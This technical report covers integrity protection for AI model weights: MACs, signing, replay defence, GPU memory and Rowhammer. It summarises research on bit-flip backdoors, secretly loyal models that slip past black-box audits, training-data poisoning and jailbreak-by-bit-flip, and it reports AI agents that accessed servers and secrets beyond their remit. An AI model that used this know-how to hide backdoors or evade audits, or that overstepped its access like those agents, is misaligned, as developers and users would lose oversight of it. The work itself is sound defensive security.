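Clean copies also help the developer, who can check a suspect file against one and use it to restore the weights. The comparison has to use the decrypted data or its hash, because copies of the same weights encrypted under different keys have different ciphertexts.

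### An attacker who writes blindly

With XTS, a blind attacker can cause an outage or, in a quantized model, perhaps a small loss of quality, but has almost no chance of producing a particular behaviour.

A MAC stops an attacker from altering stored weights unnoticed if the server checks the tag before it uses the weights. With a 16-byte tag, an altered file would pass about once in 2¹²⁸ tries. The attacker could still keep the model from loading by damaging the file, because the server would reject it, but the developer would know why and could load another copy.

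### An attacker who knows the plaintext

Encryption can't hide weights that anyone can download. Many companies run public models such as Llama or Qwen, and *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) assumes an attacker who studies a downloaded copy before flipping bits in the target copy. The paper cites research in which outsiders identified the exact version of a public model behind a service after a few exchanges with it.

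The attacker may not need the exact weights. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (*Invisible Hands*, 2025) selected bits by studying a public model with the same architecture as the target. They tested six open language models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats and report that the same locations remained vulnerable after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in models that handle both images and text, which often contain an existing language model. Flipping the bits that the researchers had selected in the original language model cut the combined model's accuracy by at least half in the cases they tested.

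These results are most worrying for companies that build on public models. If a developer trains a model from scratch and keeps its weights secret, outsiders have no closely related model to study. The experiments also assume that the attacker can flip specific bits in unencrypted weights.

Knowing the weights helps an attacker most when they are encrypted in CTR mode without a MAC, because he can then set them to any values he likes. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights in the memory of small devices, uses AES in CTR mode and calls the missing integrity check a "security-critical gap". With XTS, the attacker knows which weights he is destroying but can't predict what will replace them.

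This lack of control would probably ruin any precise edit. *ROBBIN* (2026) examines attempts to use Rowhammer to plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Rowhammer often flips unintended bits too, which can weaken the backdoor and reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. *ROBBIN* proposes planning for the extra flips that a particular memory chip produces, but an attacker without the key couldn't do this under XTS.

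A MAC stops an attacker whether or not they know the plaintext. An attacker who knows it can calculate the altered weights they want, but can't produce a valid tag for them without the key.

### An attacker who restores an old copy

An attacker can replace the stored model with an older version that still works and whose behaviour he may already know. He needs write access, a saved copy of the old ciphertext and a server that still has the key for it. He doesn't need to know any weights or where they are in the file.

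The attacker could replace the final model with one that the developer withdrew as unsafe, or with an unfinished training snapshot. If the developer used the same key for the snapshot and the final model, and the tags covered only the weights, the snapshot would pass the integrity check even though nobody had approved it for release.

A MAC stops an attacker from replacing the weights with an older version only if the server can also check which version is current. Behavioural tests may not help much, since the old model presumably passed the developer's tests when it was new.

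Banerjee and Aarne's threat model doesn't cover someone replacing the weights with an old valid copy. However, they recommend regularly comparing the running model with a reference hash, which would detect the replacement unless someone had also restored the old reference hash.

### An attacker who holds the key or may publish new weights

A MAC can't stop someone who holds its key or has permission to publish models, as with the upload to S3 from a stolen account.

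People who design defences against outsiders often assume that the keys are safe. *CryptoTensors*, for example, aims to protect weights from someone who has the whole file but no decryption keys. It assumes that the key service is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it. This division of work is normal in cryptography, but the developer has to protect the keys by other means.

Attackers do get hold of credentials. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers in 2026 and accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. In computing, "secrets" usually means passwords, keys and the like. The incident is evidence that an intruder can get this kind of access, but it doesn't show that anyone altered weights.

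Banerjee and Aarne list governments, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. They consider governments the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

### Do direct edits leave clear traces?

Banerjee and Aarne think poisoned training data deserves more attention than direct changes to weights. An outsider can put malicious text on the public web and wait for a developer to collect it, without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

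The paper gives random noise and *pruning* as examples of direct edits that would be easy to spot. Pruning sets weights to zero, so it leaves an unusual number of zeros. Both edits change many weights, so they are little evidence of whether anyone would notice an attacker who changes only a few.

Small edits can be much harder to notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers by flipping a single bit. On average, the backdoors worked 99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.06%. Guo and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, an attack that removed language models' safety restrictions with fewer than 25 flips.

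A loss of 0.06 percentage points on a test of 10,000 images is six extra mistakes. Suppose that a classifier is normally right 90% of the time and the developer tests it on a new random set of 10,000 images. Its score will typically vary by

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points, which is five times the loss. Running the same images through both versions and comparing the answers one by one would be more sensitive. But even that wouldn't reveal the backdoor's purpose unless one of the images contained the trigger. Comparing hashes of the two files would detect the flipped bit with practical certainty.

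Banerjee and Aarne's claim that direct edits leave clear traces is therefore too general if they mean traces in the model's performance. But they still seem right to rank direct edits low for encrypted weights. The researchers who planted hard-to-notice backdoors chose exactly which plaintext bits to change, and an attacker who can alter only the XTS ciphertext can't do that. An attacker who has the key or can reach the weights before encryption could make such edits, but could usually replace the entire model too.

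### Swapping in another model

In a model swap, the attacker trains a harmful model separately and replaces the real one with it. The replacement may be well made and show no signs of damage. Banerjee and Aarne take this threat seriously, and want developers to sign model snapshots and also to verify where each one came from at every stage of development.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that swapping a model could be much easier than poisoning its training data. The attacker doesn't have to get malicious data past filters or hope that training has the intended effect. The substituted model also doesn't have to pass the developer's audit, because the developer audited the original. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent such swaps and calls the threat a pure information-security problem.

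This was a suspicion in a rough research note from January 2026, not a finding from an inspection, and companies may have improved their controls since. The attack would also be harder for an outsider than the argument implies, because a replacement that users mistook for the original would probably have to start from the original weights. The attacker would therefore need to read the plaintext as well as publish a new file. Encryption makes reading the plaintext harder for outsiders, but many insiders can already do it.

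Checking the weights also doesn't cover everything that affects how a model behaves. Both Forethought and Banerjee & Aarne mention an attacker who changes the *system prompt*, the instructions the service gives the model before each conversation. This change would leave the weights and their hash the same.

### Tampering before the signature

A valid signature doesn't show that the file was sound when the developer signed it. If an attacker poisons the training data or edits a snapshot before the developer signs it, every later check will accept the attacker's version.

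The same problem arises when the publisher is dishonest. In 2023 and early 2024, several freely shared AI models turned out to contain malicious code, according to Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. Signatures from their makers would have been valid, so they would have helped only users who knew which publishers to trust.

Evaluation can catch some of what cryptography misses, because it examines what the model does. But behavioural tests alone are a weak defence against an attacker who is trying to hide. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained three Qwen models to push users towards extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. They got past black-box audits, which examine a model's answers without looking inside it.

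This result counts against Forethought's view, published four months earlier, that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also reports that people can already train open models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining white-box methods, which examine the weights and internal calculations, with audits of the training data. They concede that both fields are still underdeveloped.

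Evaluations can miss even faults that nobody is trying to hide. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and another affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

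### Records that others can reproduce

Detailed training records would let an auditor check how a model was trained. Each training step calculates new weights from the old weights, a batch of data, the settings and the random seed. If the calculation is exactly repeatable, an auditor can rerun a step and check whether the result matches the recorded weights.

An auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole training run. If she reruns a randomly chosen fraction r of the steps, and an attacker falsified t of them, her chance of finding at least one is about

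1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

With r = 1%, she would have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsified a single step. She can detect an edit between two steps with less computation, by comparing the hash of the weights at the end of one step with the hash at the start of the next. Both checks require records that the attacker hasn't also changed.

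Training isn't normally repeatable to the last bit, so a rerun may fail to match even without tampering. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research into deterministic training. Rerunning a step also doesn't detect poisoned data, because the same poisoned batch produces the same result. If somebody later discovered the poisoned data, the records would still show which models were trained on it.

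### Approval by several people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each new model before release, and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches the approved snapshot. An employee who wanted to swap the model would then have to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

The approvers can't judge a model by reading its weights, but they can check who trained it, which tests it passed and whether the hash in the test report matches the hash of the file to be deployed. Without the hash check, they might approve a good model while someone releases a different one.

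Approval also depends on people noticing what is wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding product that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The faulty change passed several human and automated reviews and the company's tests, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug was accidental and was in the software around the model, not in the weights. A deliberately disguised change would presumably be harder to catch.

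Automated reviewers may improve. When Anthropic later provided the faulty change along with the necessary surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

The approval rule has to apply to executives too. If a chief executive can waive the second signature or replace anyone who refuses to sign, the developer is still trusting one person.

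## What must an integrity check on stored weights cover?

An integrity check on stored weights has to depend on a secret, because anyone who can alter a file can also recompute an ordinary checksum. It must cover the weights themselves, the order and number of the file's pieces, and the model's name and version. Even then, an old file will pass unless the server can confirm the current version from a separate, trusted source.

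### Why a checksum fails

WEP, the security protocol of early Wi-Fi networks, computed a checksum called a CRC from each message, appended it and encrypted both with a stream cipher. The receiver decrypted the message, recomputed the checksum and dropped the message if the two differed. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed that an attacker could change messages at will and still pass this check.

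CRCs catch accidental errors well, but they are linear, which means that for any two messages x and y

c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y).

A simpler checksum with this property is the XOR of all the bytes in a message. For the bytes 5 and 9, it is 12. If an attacker flips the lowest bit of the first byte, the bytes become 4 and 9 and the checksum becomes 13. The checksum's lowest bit would flip whatever the original bytes were, so the attacker knows how to correct the checksum without being able to read the message.

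In WEP, the plaintext was a message M followed by c(M). As in CTR mode, changes to the ciphertext carried straight over to the plaintext, so an attacker could XOR a change Δ into the message and c(Δ) into the checksum. The receiver then found the message M ⊕ Δ with the checksum

c(M) ⊕ c(Δ) = c(M ⊕ Δ),

which is the right checksum for the altered message.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is not linear, so it would stop this change. But Borisov and colleagues point out that no function without a key is enough. Someone who knows the whole plaintext can XOR it with the ciphertext to get the keystream, then encrypt a different message along with its correct hash. This matters for companies that run public models, because anyone can download the plaintext.

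Because WEP did not protect integrity, it also failed to keep messages secret. An attacker could change the destination address in an encrypted message so that the network's own equipment would decrypt it and forward it to him. Borisov and colleagues conclude that WEP needed a message authentication code (MAC).

### How a MAC works

HMAC-SHA256, a common MAC, applies the hash function SHA-256 (written H) twice:

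tag = H(k₂ ‖ H(k₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the data, ‖ joins two strings, and k₁ and k₂ are each made by XORing the secret key with a different fixed constant. The developer stores the tag with the file. The server, which also has the key, recomputes the tag from the file it receives and compares it with the stored tag.

The outer hash prevents an attacker who doesn't know the key from producing a valid tag for a longer file. If the tag were just H(k ‖ m), the attacker could do this by continuing the calculation from the tag, because SHA-256 processes data one block at a time and its final output is all anyone needs to continue.

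An attacker without the key can only guess the tag. A tag of t bits has 2ᵗ possible values, so each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. At a million guesses per second, trying every value of a 32-bit tag would take about 72 minutes, and trying every value of a 128-bit tag would take about 10²⁵ years. An attacker who alters a weight file gets only one guess each time the file is loaded, but the file has ample room for a long tag anyway.

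### Rejecting altered data before use

Software can compute the tag from the ciphertext instead of the plaintext, which is called *encrypt-then-MAC*. The server then decrypts the file only if the tag matches, so altered data never reaches the decryption code or the model loader.

AES-GCM combines encryption with an integrity check. Its tag covers the ciphertext and any extra data that the developer wants to protect but doesn't need to hide. A developer can get similar protection by adding HMAC to XTS or CTR, with separate keys for encryption and for the tag. Software can ignore a separate tag and decrypt anyway, while in modes like GCM the check is part of decryption, according to *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018). Ignoring the tag might help an engineer rescue a damaged file, but a careless setting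 could also switch the protection off.

GCM needs a new number, called a *nonce*, for each encryption with the same key. Brož and colleagues describe repeating a nonce as fatal, because it can let an attacker forge tags. A nonce usually has 96 bits, and if software picks n of them at random, the chance of a repeat is about n²/2⁹⁷. If a developer encrypts a 2-terabyte (TB) weight file once, in pieces of 1 MiB (about a million bytes), the chance is roughly 2 in 10¹⁷. A disk that rewrote 250,000 sectors every second would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a repeat within a year. GCM with random nonces therefore suits finished weight files better than disks that are constantly rewritten.

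Splitting the file into separately tagged pieces also lets a server check each piece without first reading all 2 TB, but the developer then has to show that the pieces belong together.

### What the tag has to bind

If each tag covers only the contents of its piece, an attacker could swap two pieces and both would still pass the check. Many layers of a language model have the same shape, so the loader might put one layer's weights in another layer's place without an error. If the tag also covers the piece's position, the swapped pieces fail the check. Brož and colleagues do this for disks by including the sector number in the data that the tag protects.

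For piece number i of a file with n pieces, a suitable tag is

tagᵢ = MAC(k, name, version, n, i, Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the piece's ciphertext. The name stops an attacker from inserting a piece of another model that the developer protects with the same key. The version stops him from mixing old pieces with new ones. The total number n exposes a file that somebody has cut short, as long as the server checks that it has received all n pieces.

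The software also has to keep these fields separate. If it joined the name and version as text, version 12 of "model-1" and version 2 of "model-11" would both become "model-112", and the check could accept a tag for one as a tag for the other. Giving each field a fixed length prevents this.

A model also needs files other than its weights, such as its configuration and its tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. If an attacker changed the tokenizer, the model would receive the wrong input even if every weight was correct. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a single signed list, called a *manifest*, with a hash for each file. The server should also reject any file not on the list, because an attacker could otherwise add one that the loader uses.

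### Which version is current

The tags on an old weights file remain valid, so the server also needs to get the current version number from a source that the attacker can't reset to an earlier value.

Disks have the same problem. Brož and colleagues explain that without trusted storage separate from the disk, nobody can tell the current contents from an older snapshot. They mention a tamper-evident counter as a solution but leave replay protection out of their software, because ordinary disks have no trusted place to keep the counter.

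An AI developer can guard against replayed old weights by keeping the version number in hardware that only allows increases, or by publishing a signed statement that names the current version. An attacker could replay an old statement too, so each statement needs an expiry date and the server needs a reliable clock. If statements expire after a day, an attacker who controls everything a server receives can keep it on the old model for about a day at most. But if the signing service fails for longer than that, servers have to stop loading the model or give up the protection.

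Servers could also record the highest version they have loaded, but a new machine has no such record, and services start new machines whenever demand rises.

Developers sometimes have good reason to return to earlier weights, for example when a release turns out to be faulty. They can re-release the old weights under a new version number, which requires no exception to the rule.

### Who can create a valid tag

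Any server that holds a MAC key can forge files that the others accept. With signatures, the developer can keep the private key on one well-guarded machine. An outside auditor can also check a signature, but a MAC would be weak evidence because any of the developer's servers could have produced it.

A signature takes more computation than a MAC, but this hardly matters for a large file because the software signs only a short hash of it. A developer can also use both. GCM tags let a server reject altered ciphertext piece by piece, and a signed hash of the decrypted weights exposes a change even if someone has used the GCM key to make valid tags for the altered file.

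Anyone can create a key pair and sign a model, so the server also has to check who signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to compare the signer's identity with their own policy before checking the file.

If a private key leaks, an attacker can use it to sign files until people stop trusting it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk with certificates that last about ten minutes. The signer proves their identity by logging in, signs the file and discards the key. A flaw undermined this protection until November 2026. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an attacker with one stolen login token could have kept forging signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on the day Chainguard reported the problem.

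Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify a model after its certificate has expired. This is necessary for models that stay in use for months, but it also means that an expired certificate doesn't stop an old model from passing verification.

Developers may also have to change their signature algorithm. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies did not name the affected algorithms but said NIST's post-quantum standards, which should resist quantum computers, were not among them. In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys for ECDSA with the P-256 curve, a common signature algorithm. If the old signature algorithm fails but the hash function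 is still sound, a developer with a trustworthy record of the weights' hashes can sign those hashes with a new algorithm without reading terabytes of weights.

### Hashing the plaintext or the ciphertext

A hash of the plaintext identifies the weights whichever key encrypts them, but a server must decrypt the file before it can check the hash. A published hash also lets outsiders recognise a public model that a company might prefer not to name.

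A hash of the ciphertext lets a storage provider or backup operator check the file without being able to read it. The hash changes whenever the developer encrypts the weights again, so someone has to keep a reliable record of which ciphertext belongs to which model. Developers who also want a check that stays valid after re-encryption can put a tag on the ciphertext and sign a hash of the plaintext.

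### When the signed file is not the file in use

A developer may sign the full-precision weights while users run a quantized copy with a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could recreate such copies from the original weights and compare the results. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp uses, 198 contained a weight file. None of those 198 recorded the full build environment (the compiler, type of processor and floating-point settings), so none met the paper's standard for independent verification.

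Liu and Tsai acknowledge that this result is partly a matter of definition, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. They also tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories that had published their other inputs. The published information alone wasn't enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each weight matrix, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors and five on ARM processors.

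The compiler setting affects how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds. Quantization software searches for the scale that best fits each block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can make it choose a different one. One setting produced identical files on all the platforms Liu and Tsai tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

Tampering is much harder to detect without an exact match. In tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, could go undetected among harmless rounding differences. The statistical test also missed a targeted change.

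A signature from whoever quantized the model doesn't rule out tampering, because that person could have altered the file before signing it. A developer that quantizes its own models can sign the quantized files directly and record how it made them. It can do the same for copies that its engineers rearrange in advance to load faster.

### The cost of tags

The space that tags take up depends on how much data each one covers. For a 2 TB file with 16-byte tags:

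| Data per tag | Number of tags | Space for tags | Compared with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 31 billion | 500 GB | 25% |
| 4 KiB | 488 million | 7.8 GB | 0.39% |
| 1 MiB | 1.9 million | about 30 MB | 0.0015% |

Small pieces suit computer memory because a processor constantly reads and writes scattered 64-byte lines. The processor has to read a whole piece to check any part of it, so using one tag per MiB would make memory extremely slow. But full-length tags for every line would take up a lot of space, which helps explain why Intel shortened its tags to 28 bits.

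A server usually reads a weight file from start to finish and needs nearly all of it, so checking it in large pieces adds almost no overhead.

### Merkle trees

When several machines share a model, each may load only part of the file. With a single hash of the whole file, every machine would have to read all 2 TB to check its part. With a Merkle tree, a machine can check its part alone, against the same signed value that the other machines use.

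To build the tree, the software hashes each piece, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four pieces with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

A machine that has only the third piece computes h₃ itself. It then combines h₃ with h₄ and the combined hash of the first two pieces to compute the root, which it compares with the signed one. The two extra hashes can come from an untrusted source, because a false one would give the wrong root.

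For a 2 TB file split into 1 MiB pieces, the hash tree has 21 levels of pairing. Checking one piece takes at most 21 extra hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256. If eight machines each load an eighth of the model, and each eighth forms its own branch of the tree, each machine hashes its own 250 GB and needs only three hashes from the rest of the tree.

A tree also makes hashing faster. SHA-256 has to process a single file in order, because each step depends on the one before. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) says that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, 2 TB would take an hour or more. With a tree, many processors can hash different pieces at once. If the developer changes one piece, the software recomputes only the hashes between that piece and the root.

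*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves hashing to the GPU and reports speeds up to 269 times those of its CPU-based comparison for models. It also tries a *lattice hash*, which adds up the hashes of all the pieces. Because order doesn't affect a sum, the software mixes each piece's position into its hash. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so if a few layers are trained further, an auditor can confirm that the others haven't changed.

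The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Neither check can detect changes made after the weights have loaded.

### Authenticated disk encryption

Khati, Mouha and Vergnaud (2016) note in *Full Disk Encryption* that designers of disk encryption commonly assume there is no room for a tag. Brož and colleagues avoided both this problem and the power failure problem that worried Ferguson, using software that has been part of Linux since version 4.12.

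Their system places extra sectors for tags between the data sectors. With AES-GCM, each sector needs 28 bytes for the nonce and tag, which take up 0.68% of the disk with 4,096-byte sectors. To survive power failures, the system writes the data and tag to a journal before writing them to their final place. It can then recover from the journal if the power fails halfway, but it has to write everything twice.

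In one test, Brož and colleagues timed a desktop computer compiling the Linux kernel, and none of the authenticated modes slowed it down by 10% or more. Direct disk reads and writes slowed more noticeably, so the slowdown depends on how heavily a program uses the disk. Setting up a disk also takes a long time because the system has to create tags even for empty sectors.

Few people seem to have adopted such protection. *File and disk encryption* (2024), a lecture from Masaryk University, describes data integrity protection in this field as "not often yet". But a developer doesn't have to wait for its storage provider, because tags on the model files work on any disk. They are also simpler to manage, since a finished weight file doesn't change and so needs no journal.

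### Model signing

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a shared format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest with a hash for every file and one signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer can sign the model without changing it.

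The format works with Sigstore, company certificates or plain keys. A developer that keeps its weights secret can run a private Sigstore service so that new models don't appear in a public log.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF says Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. Both examples concern published models, so they don't show whether leading developers check signatures on their internal weights.

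A signature check also depends on how users obtain the public key. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service during a user's first download could replace both. Users who already have the right certificate, or get it through another channel, avoid this problem.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends the OpenSSF format, but its endorsement is not independent because Google and NVIDIA staff worked on both the format and the guidance. The coalition also overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. A user who checks signatures would detect altered weights, but the distributor could still supply an old, withdrawn model with its genuine signature.

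The guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the basic level, a developer signs the finished files. More advanced developers link each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and the most advanced add signed records of training and testing that software can check. The coalition also wants developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter it before publication.

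### What a signature leaves open

A model can have a valid signature and still behave badly. Similarly, Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that, for ordinary software, a stored hash can confirm that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was ever the right file. A signature adds evidence of who approved the file, but it can't reveal tampering before approval.

The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that developers also sign specific claims, such as a model's score on a named test. Binding the score to the hash of the weights prevents someone from attaching a good result to a different model. But the signature is still valid if the tester made a mistake or lied, so a user who relies on the score has to trust the tester or repeat the test.

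## Can weights be checked while the model runs?

Hardware can check weights each time a processor reads them from memory, and in simulations this often slows processing by only a few per cent. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs appear to rely instead on encrypted transfers and on blocking access to their memory. A developer can also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. This needs no new hardware, but it can miss a change that an attacker makes and reverses between two checks.

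### After the file has passed

A server typically checks a weight file once, when it loads the model, and may then use the copy in memory for weeks. The model has to read all or many of its weights again at each step of writing, which produces one token (a word or part of a word). At an illustrative 50 steps a second, a server could read each weight about 60 million times in two weeks without checking it again.

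Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Spoczynski and Melara describe a common case, in which the main processor hashes the model before the server copies it to the GPU. Someone with access to the GPU's memory or to the link between the processor and the GPU could change the weights after the hash has matched. Saving the result of the check doesn't help, because the saved result stays the same when the weights change.

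Hashing the copy that has arrived in the GPU covers the transfer, but not the weeks that follow.

### What protects GPU memory today

Confidential computing began with the main processor and its memory. NVIDIA extended it to GPUs in its Hopper and then Blackwell generations, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The aim is to put the protected virtual machine and the GPU inside one boundary that the machine's owner can't cross.

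Weights enter the GPU through a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it there, and the GPU copies it and decrypts it into its own memory. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, this step uses AES-GCM, so the authentication tag would expose a host that altered weights on the way. The company says that everything in the H100, a Hopper GPU, runs in plaintext after that.

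In confidential mode, the H100 protects the plaintext by blocking traffic into and out of a protected region of its memory, according to the slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*. NVIDIA also places the H100's 80 GB of memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no memory slot for an interposer like the one Battering RAM used. NVIDIA describes the whole system as protecting the integrity of code and data. That is fair for an attacker who has to go through the GPU's normal interfaces, but blocking access doesn't detect a bit that has changed in some other way.

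NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode for Blackwell that gives each protected virtual machine one GPU and encrypts the traffic between that GPU and its external memory. They do not mention authentication in that description. If an attacker altered that memory, the effect would depend on the encryption mode and on whether the GPU also checks an authentication tag.

| NVIDIA product | Does it encrypt its memory? | What protects the memory from changes? |
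|---|---|---|
| H100 in confidential mode | No | Blocked access |
| Blackwell, one GPU for each virtual machine | Yes | No tag mentioned |
| Jetson Orin and Thor | Yes, with XTS | No cryptographic check |

A confidential GPU's security also depends on the main processor. The weights pass through that processor's protected memory on their way to the GPU, and some stay there if the model is too big for the GPUs. That memory is vulnerable to the replay attacks that DDRop demonstrated.

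### Disturbed GPU memory

Blocking access doesn't stop Rowhammer, because the attacker never writes to the bits that change. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites GPUHammer (2025) and later work as confirmation that Rowhammer can flip bits in GDDR6, a common type of GPU memory. An attacker who shares a GPU may therefore be able to corrupt its memory, but this doesn't show that the attacker could change an encrypted weight to a chosen value.

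Yamamoto and Matsuura report that GPUs with this kind of memory commonly come with error correction switched off, and that tenants can turn it off. Switching it on and preventing tenants from changing the setting is an obvious first step, although three or more bit flips in the same stretch of memory can defeat error correction.

The KV cache is also at risk. It stores a language model's intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the popular server program vLLM keeps one copy of those results for all of them.

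Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip single bits in the shared copy while Qwen3-8B was running. At 13 of the 16 bit positions in a bfloat16 number, fewer than 1% of the flips made the answers nonsensical. More often, some of the answers changed but still read well. In one, a sentence about naming an atom had "Oxygen" instead of "Helium". The damage did not fade over 24,000 later requests to two models, because vLLM never rewrites a finished block.

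The researchers could flip any bit they chose. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to do this to such a block. They propose a checksum that vLLM compares before it uses a block. This limits the damage from a single flipped bit to one batch of requests and hardly slows the server. A hash of the weights would not detect this damage, because the weights are still correct.

### Error correction and keyed checks

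Error-correcting codes assume that errors are rare and random. Server memory commonly stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two. *Voodoo* (Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2024) warns that if more bits are wrong, the memory may fail to detect the errors or may "correct" the data to another wrong value.

The code also contains no secret, so an attacker can compute the right check bits for altered data, as he could with any ordinary checksum but not with a MAC.

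A MAC detects any number of wrong bits but doesn't show where they are. In *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption*, Yitbarek and Austin (2018) propose finding them by trial. When the MAC of a 64-byte line doesn't match, the hardware flips each of the 512 bits in turn and rechecks the MAC after each flip. If that fails, it tries all 130,816 pairs. They estimate that even the pairs would take only hundreds of nanoseconds, because special hardware can compute such a MAC in one clock cycle.

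Repair by trial makes forgery easier, because a false line can now pass in many more ways. Counting the line as it stands, the single flips and the pairs, the hardware tries 131,329 versions. With the 56-bit MAC that Yitbarek and Austin use, the chance that an altered line passes rises from 2⁻⁵⁶ to about

131,329 / 2⁵⁶ ≈ 2⁻³⁹,

or one in 550 billion. That is still a small chance, but a tag of 28 bits, as in Intel's TDX, could not afford the same loss.

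Lamster and colleagues avoid the search by using a MAC that can also be used to calculate which part of the line is damaged. In their simulations, it detected all errors confined to one memory chip and repaired 99% of them, compared with about 62% for the usual code. The complete design, which also guards against some software bugs, slowed programs by 1.4% on average.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) adds a key to error correction. The method hides the check bits in the least important bits of layers that tolerate small changes. A secret shuffle determines which weights share a set of check bits, so an attacker can't deliberately concentrate more errors in one group of weights than its check bits can repair. After a published attack cut Llama-3-8B's score on the MMLU exam from 70% to 37%, the method restored it to 70%.

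SANAI is built to keep a model working, not to reveal tampering. It protects only the most important bits of the most fragile layers, so it can leave changes to other bits in place.

### The price of an integrity tree

Intel's first SGX design prevented replay with a tree of counters. Yitbarek and Austin calculate how much extra memory this requires. SGX keeps a 7-byte counter and a 7-byte MAC for each 64 bytes of data. Each adds 10.9%, and together they add 21.9%, or 17.5 GB for 80 GB of data, not including the tree itself.

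SGX reduces the extra reading by caching recently used counters and MACs on the chip, which helps if the program soon returns to the same part of memory.

Yitbarek and Austin cut the extra space from about 22% to 2% with two changes. They put the MAC where error-correcting memory normally keeps its check bits, so it arrives with the data. This made programs up to 15% faster than with ordinary authenticated encryption. They also grouped the counters for each 4,096 bytes of memory, storing one in full and only the others' differences from it.

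The second change would suit weights especially well. Nobody rewrites them while the model runs, so all the counters in a group would stay equal.

### Using the regularity of neural networks

If the counters never change, the chip doesn't need to store them in memory. It can keep one version number for the whole model and include it, with the address, in every MAC. An old block then fails the check, so the chip doesn't need a tree. The KV cache does change, but the program fixes the order of the changes in advance, so the chip can work out the right version for each part.

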